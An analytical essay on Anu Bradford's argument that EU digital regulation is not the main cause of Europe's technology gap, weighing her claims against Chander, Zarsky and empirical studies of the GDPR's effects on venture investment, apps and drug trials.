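# Anu Bradford's "false choice" between digital regulation and innovation

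## The belief before 2024 that Europe regulates and America innovates

Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, studies how governments regulate technology companies. Her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes how European Union rules shape business far outside Europe, and *Digital Empires* (2023) compares the American, Chinese and European ways of governing technology. In her 2024 Northwestern University Law Review article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, she disputed the belief that the EU has few large technology companies because it regulates them strictly, and that the United States has many because it does not. This belief was common among technology companies, American lawmakers and some legal scholars.

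The belief combines two observations, that Europe regulates technology more strictly and that its technology industry lags behind America's, with the claim that regulation holds back innovation. The argument is that complying with strict rules takes money that might otherwise go to research, and that the legal risk they create makes investors wary of young companies. As a result, fewer companies start, and fewer of those grow large. People held this view in a weak form (a given rule reduces innovation somewhat) and a strong form (such rules explain Europe's lag), often without separating the two. The strong form is much harder to establish, because the United States and Europe differ in many ways besides their technology law.

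### The legal contrast

Bradford uses "digital regulation" to mean laws and enforcement that target technology companies or strongly affect them. The term includes privacy and antitrust law, which also apply to other industries.

The best-known American rule is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a Facebook user libels someone, the victim can sue the user but not Meta, Facebook's owner. The section also protects Meta if it takes the post down. When Bradford completed a draft of her article in March 2024, Congress had passed some narrow privacy statutes, including one for children under thirteen, but no general privacy law. It also had not updated the antitrust statutes for online platforms or regulated artificial intelligence.

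By then the EU had legislated in all of these areas or was about to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018, limits how organizations collect and use personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 restricts what the EU considers anticompetitive practices by the largest platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of the same year governs how online services handle illegal and harmful content. The AI Act of 2024 imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. These laws had broad political support. The European Parliament, for example, passed the DMA by 588 votes to 11, with 31 abstentions.

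All four are regulations in the EU's technical sense, which means they apply directly in every member state. A directive instead sets a result that each member state reaches through its own law. The GDPR replaced a directive from 1995. In an early case under that directive, Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish churchgoer, put personal details about fellow parishioners on a website, including that one had injured her foot. Sweden prosecuted her under the Swedish law that implemented the directive, and in 2003 the European Court of Justice found that she had broken European privacy law. Directives also allowed national laws to differ. Some countries, for example, gave search engines a protection from liability that the EU's directive on electronic commerce did not include.

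### The technology gap

Nobody in this dispute denies that Europe is behind. Bradford reports that European companies made up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, against 73% for American ones. Those shares come from a February 2020 article in The Economist, so they were already four years old when she cited them. She also reports that 14 of the top 100 "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than $1 billion, were European in January 2024. Six of those were British, so at most eight were from the EU. Forbes's 2023 list of the twenty largest technology companies included eleven American companies and three based in the EU.

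More recent counts cover listed companies in every industry, so they do not directly update the platform figure. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), 56 of the world's 100 most valuable listed companies were American on June 30, 2026. Sixteen were European, including nine from Britain and Switzerland, down from 46 European companies in 2007. Rösch-Rütsche (2026), in *EY market capitalisation analysis 1H26*, counted 38 technology companies among the 100 and no European company in the top ten. The American lead is wider by value. PwC's *Global Top 100 companies by market capitalisation* (2026) put the US share at 75% on March 31.

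Venture capital for European AI companies reached a record $21.8 billion in 2025, up 58% in a year, according to Dealroom's *State of AI in Europe* (2026). Europe's technology sector can still lose ground to America's even while it grows quickly.

### Chander on liability

The legal scholar Anupam Chander made a detailed case that law produced this gap. Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, began with the usual explanations for the region's success: two great universities, nearby venture capital and a dense cluster of skilled workers. These may explain why Silicon Valley outgrew other parts of the United States, he argued, but not why other countries failed to produce anything similar. (Bradford's draft dates the article to 2015, but the Emory Law Journal published Chander in 2014.)

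His own explanation starts with the risk a company takes when it lets strangers publish on its site. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher for an allegedly defamatory post on its bulletin board. Congress undid the ruling the next year with Section 230. Courts then read the section broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that it protected even a service that knew about a defamatory post and left it up.

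Section 230 does not cover copyright, and American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. Such awards could bankrupt a site with millions of uploads. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 removed much of this risk by shielding companies that host users' files from liability if they take down infringing material when the owner complains and ban repeat offenders. American courts could also allow new uses of copyrighted work under the flexible doctrine of "fair use", as one did for the thumbnails in Google's image search.

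The lack of a general privacy law helped American companies. In 1995, a Clinton administration task force proposed that websites voluntarily tell users how the sites would use their data and ask for consent. Companies that relied on advertising could therefore collect a lot of data, release a product early and change it if users objected.

Chander argued that these laws mattered most when a young company needed money. He imagined a venture capital firm around 2005 considering a start-up that let millions of users share text, photos and videos but was losing a lot of money. If courts could hold the start-up responsible for its users' infringements, or order it to check every post, the firm might lose a hundred-million-dollar investment to damages and legal fees. American law made that loss much less likely.

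European law gave less protection than American law. The Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 shielded companies that host users' material, but it set out no formal procedure for taking material down and left courts freer to issue orders against online services. Two trademark cases against eBay show the difference. In 2010 an American appeals court largely sided with eBay against the jeweler Tiffany over counterfeit goods that users sold on the site. A year later, in a similar case that L'Oréal brought, the European Court of Justice held that eBay would lose its immunity if it had played an active enough role to know about or control the offers.

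Chander's main privacy example is Facebook's News Feed, which from 2006 automatically showed users what their friends were doing on the site. Users protested, but the American government did nothing. The EU's 1995 directive required a person's "unambiguous" consent before a company processed personal data, and Facebook had enrolled everyone by default. Chander asked whether a European network could have launched such a feature, but left the question open. He also described a real case in which a privacy law blocked a feature. When Netflix linked its service to Facebook in 2011, it did so in all of its 45 countries except the United States, because of a 1988 American law on the privacy of video rentals.

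These cases are good evidence that a privacy or liability rule can block a particular product, but they don't show how many European companies failed because of such rules. Germany's StudiVZ and other local social networks operated under European law for years. Chander replied that they could shelter behind the larger American companies, and that legal risk still made it harder for them to raise money and add features. He also cautioned that what works in one country might not work in another. He disclosed that Google research awards supported the work.

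### Zarsky on privacy

Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, looked only at privacy law. *The Privacy–Innovation Conundrum* (Zarsky 2015) set out five ways privacy law might affect innovation. Four were favorable: it might make people trust online services, give them more freedom to be creative, help new companies compete, or lead companies to invent products that protect privacy. The fifth was that it reduces innovation by restricting the data companies can use. Zarsky then compared the EU with the United States. The EU had stricter privacy law and a much weaker internet industry, which fits only the fifth theory.

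Zarsky thought the damage would come from rules that were vague or too broad. European law required companies to notify people, obtain their consent and use data only for a stated purpose. Most people want that protection for their medical records, but the same principles apply to things that many people accept, such as photographs of their houses on Google Street View. An entrepreneur with such an idea cannot rely on regulators to leave the rules unenforced, and may drop it or take it to the United States.

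One objection is that Google and Facebook did very well in Europe, where they also had to obey European law. Zarsky answered that regulators enforced the rules against them late and only in part. A European founder could not have known this in advance.

Zarsky called the link between strict privacy law and weak innovation "inescapable", a word Bradford quotes in her draft. She does not mention how heavily he qualified the claim. He wrote that a comparison of two cases has "extremely limited and speculative" value, and he listed other possible causes, including scarce venture capital, a fear of failure in European business and the American companies' head start. He also said that a third factor might explain both Europe's privacy laws and its weak internet industry.

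Zarsky did not think the usual explanations were enough either. France had Minitel, a computer network that began in the early 1980s and eventually reached 35 million telephone subscribers. StudiVZ was once so popular that Facebook tried to buy it. Both had funding and an early start, so some Europeans could raise money and take risks. These examples weaken the other explanations but do little to support the one about privacy. Minitel lost its users to the internet, and by Zarsky's own account Facebook had a better product than StudiVZ.

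His policy advice was also cautious. He thought the EU might loosen its privacy rules where people cared least about them if further research showed that privacy law reduced innovation. He also considered the opposite course, strict privacy rules for the whole world, which might push companies toward products that give users more control, but he rejected it as too great a gamble. In discussing this option, he wrote that under strict European rules everywhere we "might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon", another line that Bradford quotes.

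### The belief in lobbying and in Congress

In politics the argument usually came without these qualifications. When the US government asked for comments on "big data" and a possible consumer privacy bill of rights, the Internet Association, a trade group, warned in a 2014 filing that any legislation at that point could hold back new technologies before they developed (quoted in Lev-Aretz and Strandburg, *Better Together*, 2019). The published version of that article, *Privacy Regulation and Innovation Policy* (2020), describes such warnings as the routine response to privacy proposals.

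Google made a similar case in 2022 against the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop anticompetitive practices by the largest technology companies. Bradford quotes Google's warning that the bill would be "a dramatic reversal" of the approach behind American technological leadership. In 2021 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who chaired the US National Security Commission on AI, called the EU's proposed AI Act "a very big setback" for Europe.

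Members of Congress said much the same. At a 2012 hearing on privacy, Representative Marsha Blackburn warned against the "European privacy model", saying that revenues fall and innovation stalls under it. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee debated a package of antitrust bills, several of them aimed at large platforms. Steve Chabot, a Republican, said the bills were "going to hurt innovation". Two Democrats, Eric Swalwell and Zoe Lofgren, worried that they would weaken the United States against foreign competitors.

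It is hard to say how much the belief did to stop these bills, because opponents also raised concerns about national security and privacy, and Congress was deadlocked along party lines. Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent more than $55 million on federal lobbying in 2021, up from $34 million the year before.

According to Bradford, many people who wanted more regulation also believed it would reduce innovation, but thought the protection was worth it. Shira Ovide, for example, conceded in The New York Times in 2022 that more government intervention would slow technology down. Chander described the same trade-off in America, where weak privacy law and limited liability meant there was "a price to be paid" for two decades of innovation. His example was the actress Christianne Carafano, who sued a dating site after someone posted a false profile with her home address. She lost because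 Section 230 protected the site from liability.

Some supporters of regulation conceded less. In 2012 Viviane Reding, the EU justice commissioner, argued that stronger privacy rules would help European companies compete, because customers would trust them with their data. Chander replied that there was little sign so far of users leaving American social networks for European ones.

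## Bradford's 2024 article and the causes it names

Reding and Chander disagreed about whether a rule that costs companies money can also help them. Bradford starts from the same question, because if the answer is yes, strict regulation does not by itself explain a weak technology industry. She accepts that compliance is costly. But some laws exist to encourage innovation, such as patent law, which gives inventors a temporary monopoly. Others have encouraged it indirectly. Many people credit the US government's 1984 breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T with helping the internet industry grow.

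### How regulation can push innovation either way

Much of the theory comes from environmental law. In 1995 the business scholar Michael Porter and his coauthor Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed regulation can prompt innovation whose gains exceed the cost of compliance, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis. A limit on pollution, for example, may force a factory to rethink how it makes its product. If the new process is better, the company that developed it first has an advantage over competitors that must meet the same limit. New companies may also enter the market with products designed for the rule. Porter called the gains "innovation offsets". He did not claim that they always exceed the costs, so researchers have to test the hypothesis for each rule.

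Porter counted only economic gains. In 1981 the legal scholar Richard Stewart had distinguished between market innovation, which a company can profit from, and social innovation, which benefits society in ways a company can't sell, such as cleaner air. A rule can reduce market innovation and increase social innovation, and some inventions provide both. The distinction helps in judging whether a rule is worthwhile, but it does little to explain the technology gap. That gap is in market innovation, and a company that earns nothing from protecting its users' privacy does not narrow it by doing so.

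Bradford illustrates both kinds of innovation with a prompt that Apple added to the iPhone in April 2021. It asks users whether an app such as Facebook may track them. Most users refused, which gave them more privacy but deprived Meta of data that it used to target advertising. In February 2022 Meta disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, and its share price fell 26%. Apple's own advertising revenue rose sharply because Apple could still use the data from its own devices.

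The example is a weak test of the Porter hypothesis. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) presents the prompt as a response to the GDPR, but Bradford is more careful in her March 2024 draft, where she writes that Apple's privacy practices can be seen as a deliberate business strategy and not only as a response to EU law. Part of Apple's gain was also merely Meta's loss. Her other example was a prediction. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, decided that Meta needed users' specific consent before using data from its own platform to personalize advertisements. Bradford suggested that this might push Meta or a competitor to invent a form of advertising that respects privacy and is still profitable.

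Economists have argued about antitrust law and innovation for much longer. Joseph Schumpeter thought that companies innovate in the hope of winning monopoly profits. Kenneth Arrow replied that a company with a monopoly gains less from a new product, because the product partly replaces profits the company already earns. Bradford reports that most economists now favor competitive markets over monopoly, though not the most competitive markets possible. The debate about the DMA involves the same disagreement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expects the law to encourage new companies to challenge the large platforms. In a study commissioned by Amazon, the consultancy Oxera concluded that the platforms would reduce their innovation by more than their challengers increased theirs. Merger control raises a similar problem, because blocking the purchase of a start-up may preserve a future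 competitor but also makes start-ups less attractive to founders who hope to sell them.

Bradford concludes that digital regulation has no single effect on innovation, and more tentatively says the same of AI rules. Her conclusion supports the claim that regulation need not reduce innovation, but it does not establish the net effect of European rules. She also accepts that the GDPR costs small companies more, relative to their size, than it costs large ones.

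### Why she doubts that digital law caused the gap

Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. No comparable company emerged in Europe in those years, although the EU had few digital rules. Bradford dates heavier regulation from 2010, when the Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. Before then, the main European laws were the 1995 privacy directive, which was less protective than the GDPR, and the Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000, which she says closely resembles Section 230.

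The GDPR, the DMA, the DSA and the AI Act came too late to explain why Google and Facebook began in America, but older laws could still be part of the reason. Chander thought the Electronic Commerce Directive protected companies much less than American law did, and his News Feed example concerned the 1995 directive. This argument about timing also doesn't cover companies that Europeans might have built after 2010.

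Bradford next argues that EU laws are milder than their critics suggest. The member states have to agree on them, which tends to remove the most extreme proposals. The laws are also meant to make trade within the EU easier. The GDPR, for example, protects personal data but also helps companies move it between member states. Her argument is a fair answer to the charge that EU law is extreme, but a weaker one to Zarsky's complaint that European privacy rules were vague, because a compromise among many governments can easily produce vague wording.

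She also points out that the EU has mostly aimed its digital rules at American companies, which kept innovating anyway. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, €4.34 billion in 2018 and €1.49 billion in 2019, and few people think this held back Google's technology. Bradford concedes that the American companies might have innovated even more without European rules. A more serious difficulty is that Google could afford the fines and the lawyers, so its survival is weak evidence about how a start-up with ten employees would fare, and that is the kind of company Europe is supposed to have lost. Zarsky (2025), who reviewed the published article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, called these three arguments insightful but added that each can be countered.

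Bradford's last argument is that without EU laws, Europe would have 27 national laws on privacy and 27 more on each of the other subjects. A company operating across Europe would have to learn and follow all of them. She concludes that laws such as the GDPR are more likely to help innovation than to harm it. This is a good reason to prefer one EU law to 27 equally strict national ones, but it does not show that the GDPR is better for innovation than a less strict EU law would be.

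### A divided market

The first cause that Bradford names is the lack of a digital single market, and the cost of dealing with many sets of rules is part of it. Online businesses usually become profitable by spreading the cost of a product over very many customers. An American company can reach hundreds of millions of people in one country, while a European company has to enter new countries much sooner and faces new costs in each. Patrick Borre, a co-founder of the ticketing company Billetto, said that a start-up in Denmark has a local market half the size of London. According to a 2020 McKinsey study, about 70% of European unicorns had to expand globally or partly globally, compared with 50% of American ones.

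Some of these barriers have nothing to do with law. The EU has 24 official languages. Amazon began as an online bookstore in the United States, where customers across the country wanted books in English, while a European bookseller would have needed a different stock for each language. Video services are hard to expand because viewers in Spain and Belgium want different films and programs. Bradford thinks EU policy can do little about these differences in language and taste.

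Other barriers result from policy. A company must register for value-added tax (VAT) in every EU country where it stores goods, and in a 2019 survey over 60% of European businesses called VAT procedures a significant or very significant obstacle. Even common EU rules can differ in practice from country to country. Under an EU directive, a video service should have to follow only the law of the country where it is based, but several member states added their own levies, reporting duties and requirements to invest in local productions. In February 2023 the Commission announced that it was taking eleven member states to court because they had not fully put EU copyright rules into national law.

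In 2015, cross-border sales made up only 4% of the digital services consumed in the EU. This figure was nine years old when Bradford cited it, and it does not separate the effect of law from that of language. Still, EU leaders accept the general point. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the Commission, said in 2020 that Europe had no Facebook partly because the EU "never gave European businesses a full single market".

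This first cause is partly about regulation. Bradford claims that European companies suffer more from the complexity of the rules than from their strictness, so a founder could complain about European regulation and still agree with her.

### Capital

A technology start-up may lose money for years, and most start-ups fail. Venture capital firms accept this because one great success can pay for many failures. Banks are more cautious, and between 1991 and 2000 they supplied 32% to 48% of venture financing in Europe, compared with 3% to 23% in the United States. Institutional investors, such as pension funds, supplied 13% to 34% in Europe and 56% to 76% in the United States.

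Bradford traces much of this difference to pension law. In the late 1970s the US government allowed pension funds to invest in riskier assets, and by some estimates the money going into venture capital funds grew tenfold in the early 1980s. In a 2017 survey of leading venture capital firms worldwide, public pension funds had provided 27% of the capital. European law still largely keeps pension funds out of private companies. American universities also invest their endowments in venture capital. They supplied about half the money in each partnership that the firm Greylock raised from the 1970s onward. Most European universities have no significant endowment.

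The shortage is worst when a company is trying to grow large. European start-ups can often raise their first money at home, but in late funding rounds (D and E), European funding as a share of American funding falls by about half. Foreign investors could make up the difference, but American venture capitalists prefer companies near them, where they know the founders and can watch their money. This preference seems to be weakening, since their investments in European companies tripled between 2020 and 2021, to $83 billion.

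Chander thought that legal risk itself kept investors away from start-ups. If he was right, some of Europe's shortage of capital, which Bradford treats as a separate cause, may be an effect of its digital law. But digital law cannot explain the American pension reform or the size of American endowments, because both predate the commercial internet.

Public money also played a part. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet. DARPA also backed the AI project that produced Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The EU has no joint defense fund that could support research on this scale.

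### Bankruptcy and attitudes to risk

Founders often begin with their own savings, personal credit and loans from family, because venture capital firms tend to invest later. If the company fails, the founder may go bankrupt too. The legal scholar John Armour compared personal insolvency law in the United States and ten European jurisdictions and found that European law was generally harsher. The harsher laws discouraged people from starting risky companies and made it harder for those who had failed to try again, which reduced the demand for venture capital.

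A 2018 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) measured the personal cost of failure, mainly by how many years pass before the law releases bankrupt people from their debts (the time to discharge) and how much property they can keep. The cost was lowest in the United States, Canada and Turkey, and among the highest in the Czech Republic, Sweden and Portugal. These rankings do not closely match the success of the countries' technology companies. Turkey has no technology hub comparable to Silicon Valley, while Sweden produced Spotify, the one European technology company that Bradford thinks internet users around the world might recognize. She also cites contrary research, including a study of a Finnish bankruptcy reform that found no effect on entrepreneurship.

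Bankruptcy law differs as well. American law makes it relatively easy for a struggling company to keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, whereas in Europe such a company is more likely to have to close and sell its assets. The EU adopted a directive in 2019 that resembles the American system, but Bradford considers progress since then slow.

Bradford thinks culture adds to the effect of the law. In a survey by EOS Gallup Europe, 50% of Europeans named insolvency as the greatest risk of starting a business, against 30% of Americans. The European Commission reported this in 2002, so it describes the period when the gap opened better than it describes Europe today. The survey also can't separate culture from law, because people have good reason to fear insolvency more in countries that punish it more.

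### Talent and labor law

A 2018 study that Bradford cites found that 55% of America's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder, or 64% if the children of immigrants are included. She could not find a directly comparable figure for Europe. Instead, she cites what she calls an imperfect substitute, that fewer than 13% of European unicorns had a founder from an ethnic minority.

According to a tracker that Bradford last consulted in March 2022, 60% of top AI researchers worked at American institutions and 11% at European ones. Over half of those in the United States were immigrants or foreign nationals, many of whom had come to study and then stayed. The brothers Patrick and John Collison also left Ireland for American universities, and they founded the payments company Stripe in San Francisco in 2010. Some of this movement is probably a result of the technology gap as well as a cause,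 since researchers have reason to go where the large technology companies already are.

Pay and ownership matter too. Start-ups often cannot afford high salaries, so they offer stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price and profit if the company grows. A 2017 study by the venture capital firm Index Ventures found that American start-ups gave employees up to 20% of the company's options, twice the European level. German law taxed employees when they received the options, before they had made any money from them. European start-ups have since become more generous, and a later study put the employees' share at 15% to 17%. European universities can also discourage founders, often by demanding a 25% stake in a company that starts on campus, while Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rarely ask for more than 10%.

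Bradford's draft deals with labor law in a single paragraph, after the four main causes. In a later essay for ProMarket, an online publication at the University of Chicago, she made inflexible labor markets a fifth cause. She wrote the essay after Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had published a report on the EU's competitiveness. She argues that when dismissing people is difficult, start-ups are slower to offer generous pay and large companies take longer to move into a new field. When generative AI advanced, American companies quickly abandoned other projects and laid off thousands of workers to pay for it. Unlike several EU countries, California also does not enforce non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a competitor, so people and their knowledge move easily between its companies.

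Pension rules, tax, bankruptcy law, visas and labor law are all regulation, but not digital regulation in Bradford's sense. She defends the GDPR and the laws that followed it, but not European regulation in general, which she argues for changing in much of the article.

### Her concessions and her advice

Bradford says that her list of causes is incomplete and that each one's contribution is hard to measure. She does not estimate how much of the gap is left for digital law to explain. She also denies having shown that digital rules "could never adversely affect innovation", a phrase that remains in the published version. But she claims that her causes have a simpler relationship to innovation than privacy or antitrust law does; nobody thinks, for example, that a divided market helps companies grow. She allows for a few exceptions, noting that European start-ups may be more careful with money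 because they have less of it, and that America's tolerance of risk also produced Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed, and the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Near the end of the draft, she goes further and writes that the causal link between strict regulation and a weak technology industry is "a perception, and not a reality". Her evidence does not support this, because it shows only that other causes matter, which does not rule out an effect from digital law. Her more cautious conclusion, that digital law is not the main cause, fits the evidence much better, but it remains a judgment without an estimate of each cause's share.

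Bradford advises the EU to keep its digital laws and work on the other causes. She recommends that it complete the digital single market, build a single market for capital, bring national bankruptcy laws closer together and welcome skilled immigrants. In the ProMarket essay, she adds that it should rethink its labor markets. She also asks whether Europe wants a "European Google" if it would depend on collecting personal data in ways that European law is meant to prevent.

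Bradford tells American lawmakers that they can adopt a federal privacy law, restrain the largest platforms and require ethical AI development without losing the country's real advantages, which are its capital markets, its bankruptcy law and its ability to attract foreign talent. Other governments, she suggests, can take some of their digital rules from Europe and their approach to capital, bankruptcy and immigration from the United States.

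## The evidence and the critics, 2024 to 2026

Bradford did not estimate how much digital law contributes to the technology gap. Economists have measured part of that contribution for one law, the GDPR. It took effect on May 25, 2018, so they can compare how things changed in Europe after that date with how they changed elsewhere. The best-known studies appeared before her article, and her draft discusses several of them.

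### Venture investment after the GDPR

The most widely quoted result comes from the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021). Using two databases of venture capital deals from January 2014 to April 2019, they took the change in the number of European deals after the GDPR and subtracted the change in American deals over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures the law's effect if the two numbers would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

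After the GDPR took effect, European start-ups made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The larger fall among data-reliant companies makes it more likely that the GDPR was the cause, since there is no obvious reason for a general slump in European investment to hit them especially hard. The effect was strongest in the first six months, and some of it remained in the next six.

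Foreign investors pulled back the most. In *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) reported that deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2%, compared with 12.1% for deals with investors from the start-up's own country. They suggested that local investors could better judge how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

The comparison with the United States has two weaknesses, which bias the estimate in opposite directions. American start-ups with European users also have to obey the GDPR, and if it hurt them too, the true effect on Europe was larger than the estimate. But investors who avoid Europe may put their money into American companies instead, which would exaggerate Europe's loss. If each side had 100 deals and ten moved from Europe to the United States, Europe would lose 10% of its deals but end up with 18% fewer than the United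 States. In his Jotwell review, Zarsky called the GDPR a natural experiment but warned that the lack of a control group limits what such studies can show.

In 2025 the same three economists and a colleague, Mario Leccese, studied the question again using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, and found milder effects. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and that the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers estimated that the EU lost about $1.6 billion a year in American investment. They found no statistically significant fall in deals or money from EU investors. The American withdrawal also eased over time, partly because more American investors joined deals led by Europeans. Jia and Wagman acknowledged support from the Data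 Catalyst Institute.

The result for EU investors is hard to reconcile with the 12.1% fall in domestic deals that the earlier work found over nearly the same years. This suggests that the estimates depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the comparison, though the result for EU investors does not prove that they were unaffected.

A later version of the paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a stricter test. It compares industries that depend more on data with those that depend less on it, in both Europe and the United States. This removes the effect of anything that affected all European start-ups equally in 2018. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%. The harm therefore looks real, although this figure covers only one kind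 of deal.

### Where the 26% figure came from

In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote that venture capital investment in European technology firms had fallen by 26% relative to the United States since the GDPR. It cited *The Constitution of Innovation*, a paper from the month before, in which Garicano, Holmström and Petit (2025) wrote that the GDPR had "reduced European Union technology venture investment by 26 percent" relative to the United States. Their endnote leads back to the 2021 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman.

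The 26.1% in that study is the fall in the number of deals, not in the amounts raised, which also fell. The data end in April 2019, eleven months after the GDPR took effect, so the figure does not cover the years from then to 2025.

Other papers changed the finding in other ways. Sánchez de la Cruz (2025), in *Europe’s TechReg Paradox*, correctly described a fall in deals but said it ran from 2016 to 2021. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, cited the study to support the claim that the EU has less venture capital than the United States because of the GDPR. The study measured a change after 2018, so it can't explain a shortage that Europe already had.

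ITIF has published two other figures from the same line of research. ITIF (2018) reported that venture capital had fallen by more than 50%, based on a draft that covered only the first months of the law. In September 2025, ITIF (2025) reported the 13% fall in investment from the United States.

### How much of the gap this could explain

Even if the GDPR had permanently cut EU venture investment by 26%, that would account for only a small part of Europe's shortage of venture capital. Nobody has shown that such a lasting fall occurred, so the following calculation is only an illustration. According to NBER, venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, a gap of 0.5 percentage points. Without a 26% fall, the EU figure would have been about 0.27% (0.2 ÷ 0.74). The GDPR would then account for 0.07 points, or 14% of the gap. A 13%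 fall would account for 6%.

The share is smaller in dollars. ITIF put the total gap in venture investment between 2015 and 2024 at $1.21 trillion, or about $121 billion a year. The $1.6 billion a year that Europe lost from American investors is 1.3% of that annual gap.

So a law can do real damage and still be a minor cause of the gap. But these calculations leave out later effects. A start-up that could not raise money in 2018 did not grow, train future founders or attract more investors. Jia and colleagues warned that a short disruption could therefore have lasting effects. Data that end in 2019 can't show how large those effects became.

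### Apps, tracking and medical research

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics and a former member of the European Parliament, collected other evidence against the GDPR in a September 2024 post on the blog Silicon Continent. In one of the studies he summarized, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps in Google's app store to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

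Bradford cites the same study but objects in a footnote that more apps do not always mean more innovation, because some apps merely copy others. Another of the study's results partly supports her. Apps launched after the GDPR had about a quarter more users on average, which suggests that the missing apps would have been less popular than most. But they would still have had users. If there are half as many new apps and they average 1.25 times as many users, the new apps together have about 37% fewer users than before. This rough estimate doesn't show how many of the missing apps were original, since a copy can also be popular.

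Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied websites' use of outside technology vendors, including advertising vendors. After the GDPR, websites used 15% fewer of these vendors. They were more likely to keep the largest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most. The effect weakened over time but persisted in the category that regulators cared about most. *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, a 2026 review of research on web tracking, reports that sites embedded fewer trackers after the GDPR but that the overall structure of the tracking industry hardly changed. Bradford accepts that the law may have strengthened the largest technology companies, which is a significant concession because those companies are American.

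The GDPR may also have changed the kind of innovation that companies attempt. Meyers and de Streel cite research by Knut Blind and colleagues in which the law appears to have reduced radical innovation and moved resources toward small improvements. That finding is awkward for Bradford, because she cites earlier work by Blind for the general claim that strict rules encourage more radical innovation than lenient ones do. In a review, Zarsky calls the findings on innovation inconclusive, with some studies showing less innovation in cutting-edge projects and more in sectors that focus on compliance.

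The clearest recent evidence of harm comes from outside the technology industry. Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao (2025) studied Phase II drug trials, which are mid-stage tests of new medicines. The drug companies that had done the most research in Europe before the GDPR ran about 18% fewer of these trials after it took effect. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines* reports that the effect was immediate and lasting. Companies also formed fewer new partnerships and worked more with existing partners, which left young firms out. These findings are strong evidence against the claim that the GDPR does no harm, but they do little to explain why Europe has not produced a company like Google.

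### Laws that widen an existing gap

Bradford argues that the technology gap opened before Europe had strict digital laws. Those laws could still have widened it, however, and the venture capital studies suggest that the GDPR did, at least for a time.

Garicano explains that this could happen because much of the cost of the GDPR is fixed, so it falls more heavily on small companies. He compares it to making everyone who bakes cookies buy a million-dollar machine, which Google can afford but a local bakery cannot. He also describes a small Spanish company whose database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 to 15,000 on the day the law took effect, because the company needed explicit consent. His post, which appeared a few weeks before the law review published Bradford's article, mentions her only as the scholar who coined "the Brussels effect". *The Constitution of Innovation* also criticizes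 the Brussels effect without discussing the article. Nicolas Petit, one of its authors, is among the colleagues Bradford thanks in her draft.

Bradford's best reply is that she already accepts that the GDPR burdens small companies, and that Garicano's evidence does not show that it is the main cause of the gap. This defends her explanation of the gap better than her advice, because whether the EU should keep its digital laws as they are depends on how they affect start-ups now. Garicano would keep the GDPR but relax its limits on how much data companies may collect and how they may reuse it, and he would give start-ups lighter rules.

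Zarsky did not explain how Bradford's arguments could be countered. One counter to her argument about timing is the 1995 privacy directive, which the EU adopted three years before Google started. Bradford calls the directive less protective than the GDPR, but *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes the GDPR as extending and refining the directive's requirements. On that view, Europe had much of its strict privacy law before the gap opened.

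The strongest answer to this objection is that similar duties may have mattered much less in 1998 because the penalties were weaker. The GDPR brought fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. Jia, Jin and Wagman found a considerably smaller effect on investment after the EU enacted the law in 2016 than after it began to apply in 2018, so investors seem to have reacted more to the prospect of penalties than to the text. The point about 1998 is only an inference, since none of these studies covers the 1990s.

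### Regulation by another name

Bradford defends only digital regulation, so a critic can accept every cause on her list and still blame other regulation, such as labor law and conflicting national rules. Meyers and de Streel make a similar distinction, setting aside tax, bankruptcy law and rules on access to capital because these affect innovation indirectly.

The distinction works for bankruptcy law but less well for the divided market. Bradford's own examples of barriers between countries include French requirements on software updates and warranties, which are digital regulation in her sense, although they are national. The GDPR itself lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, according to Garicano. Digital law therefore causes some of the harm that she attributes to a divided market.

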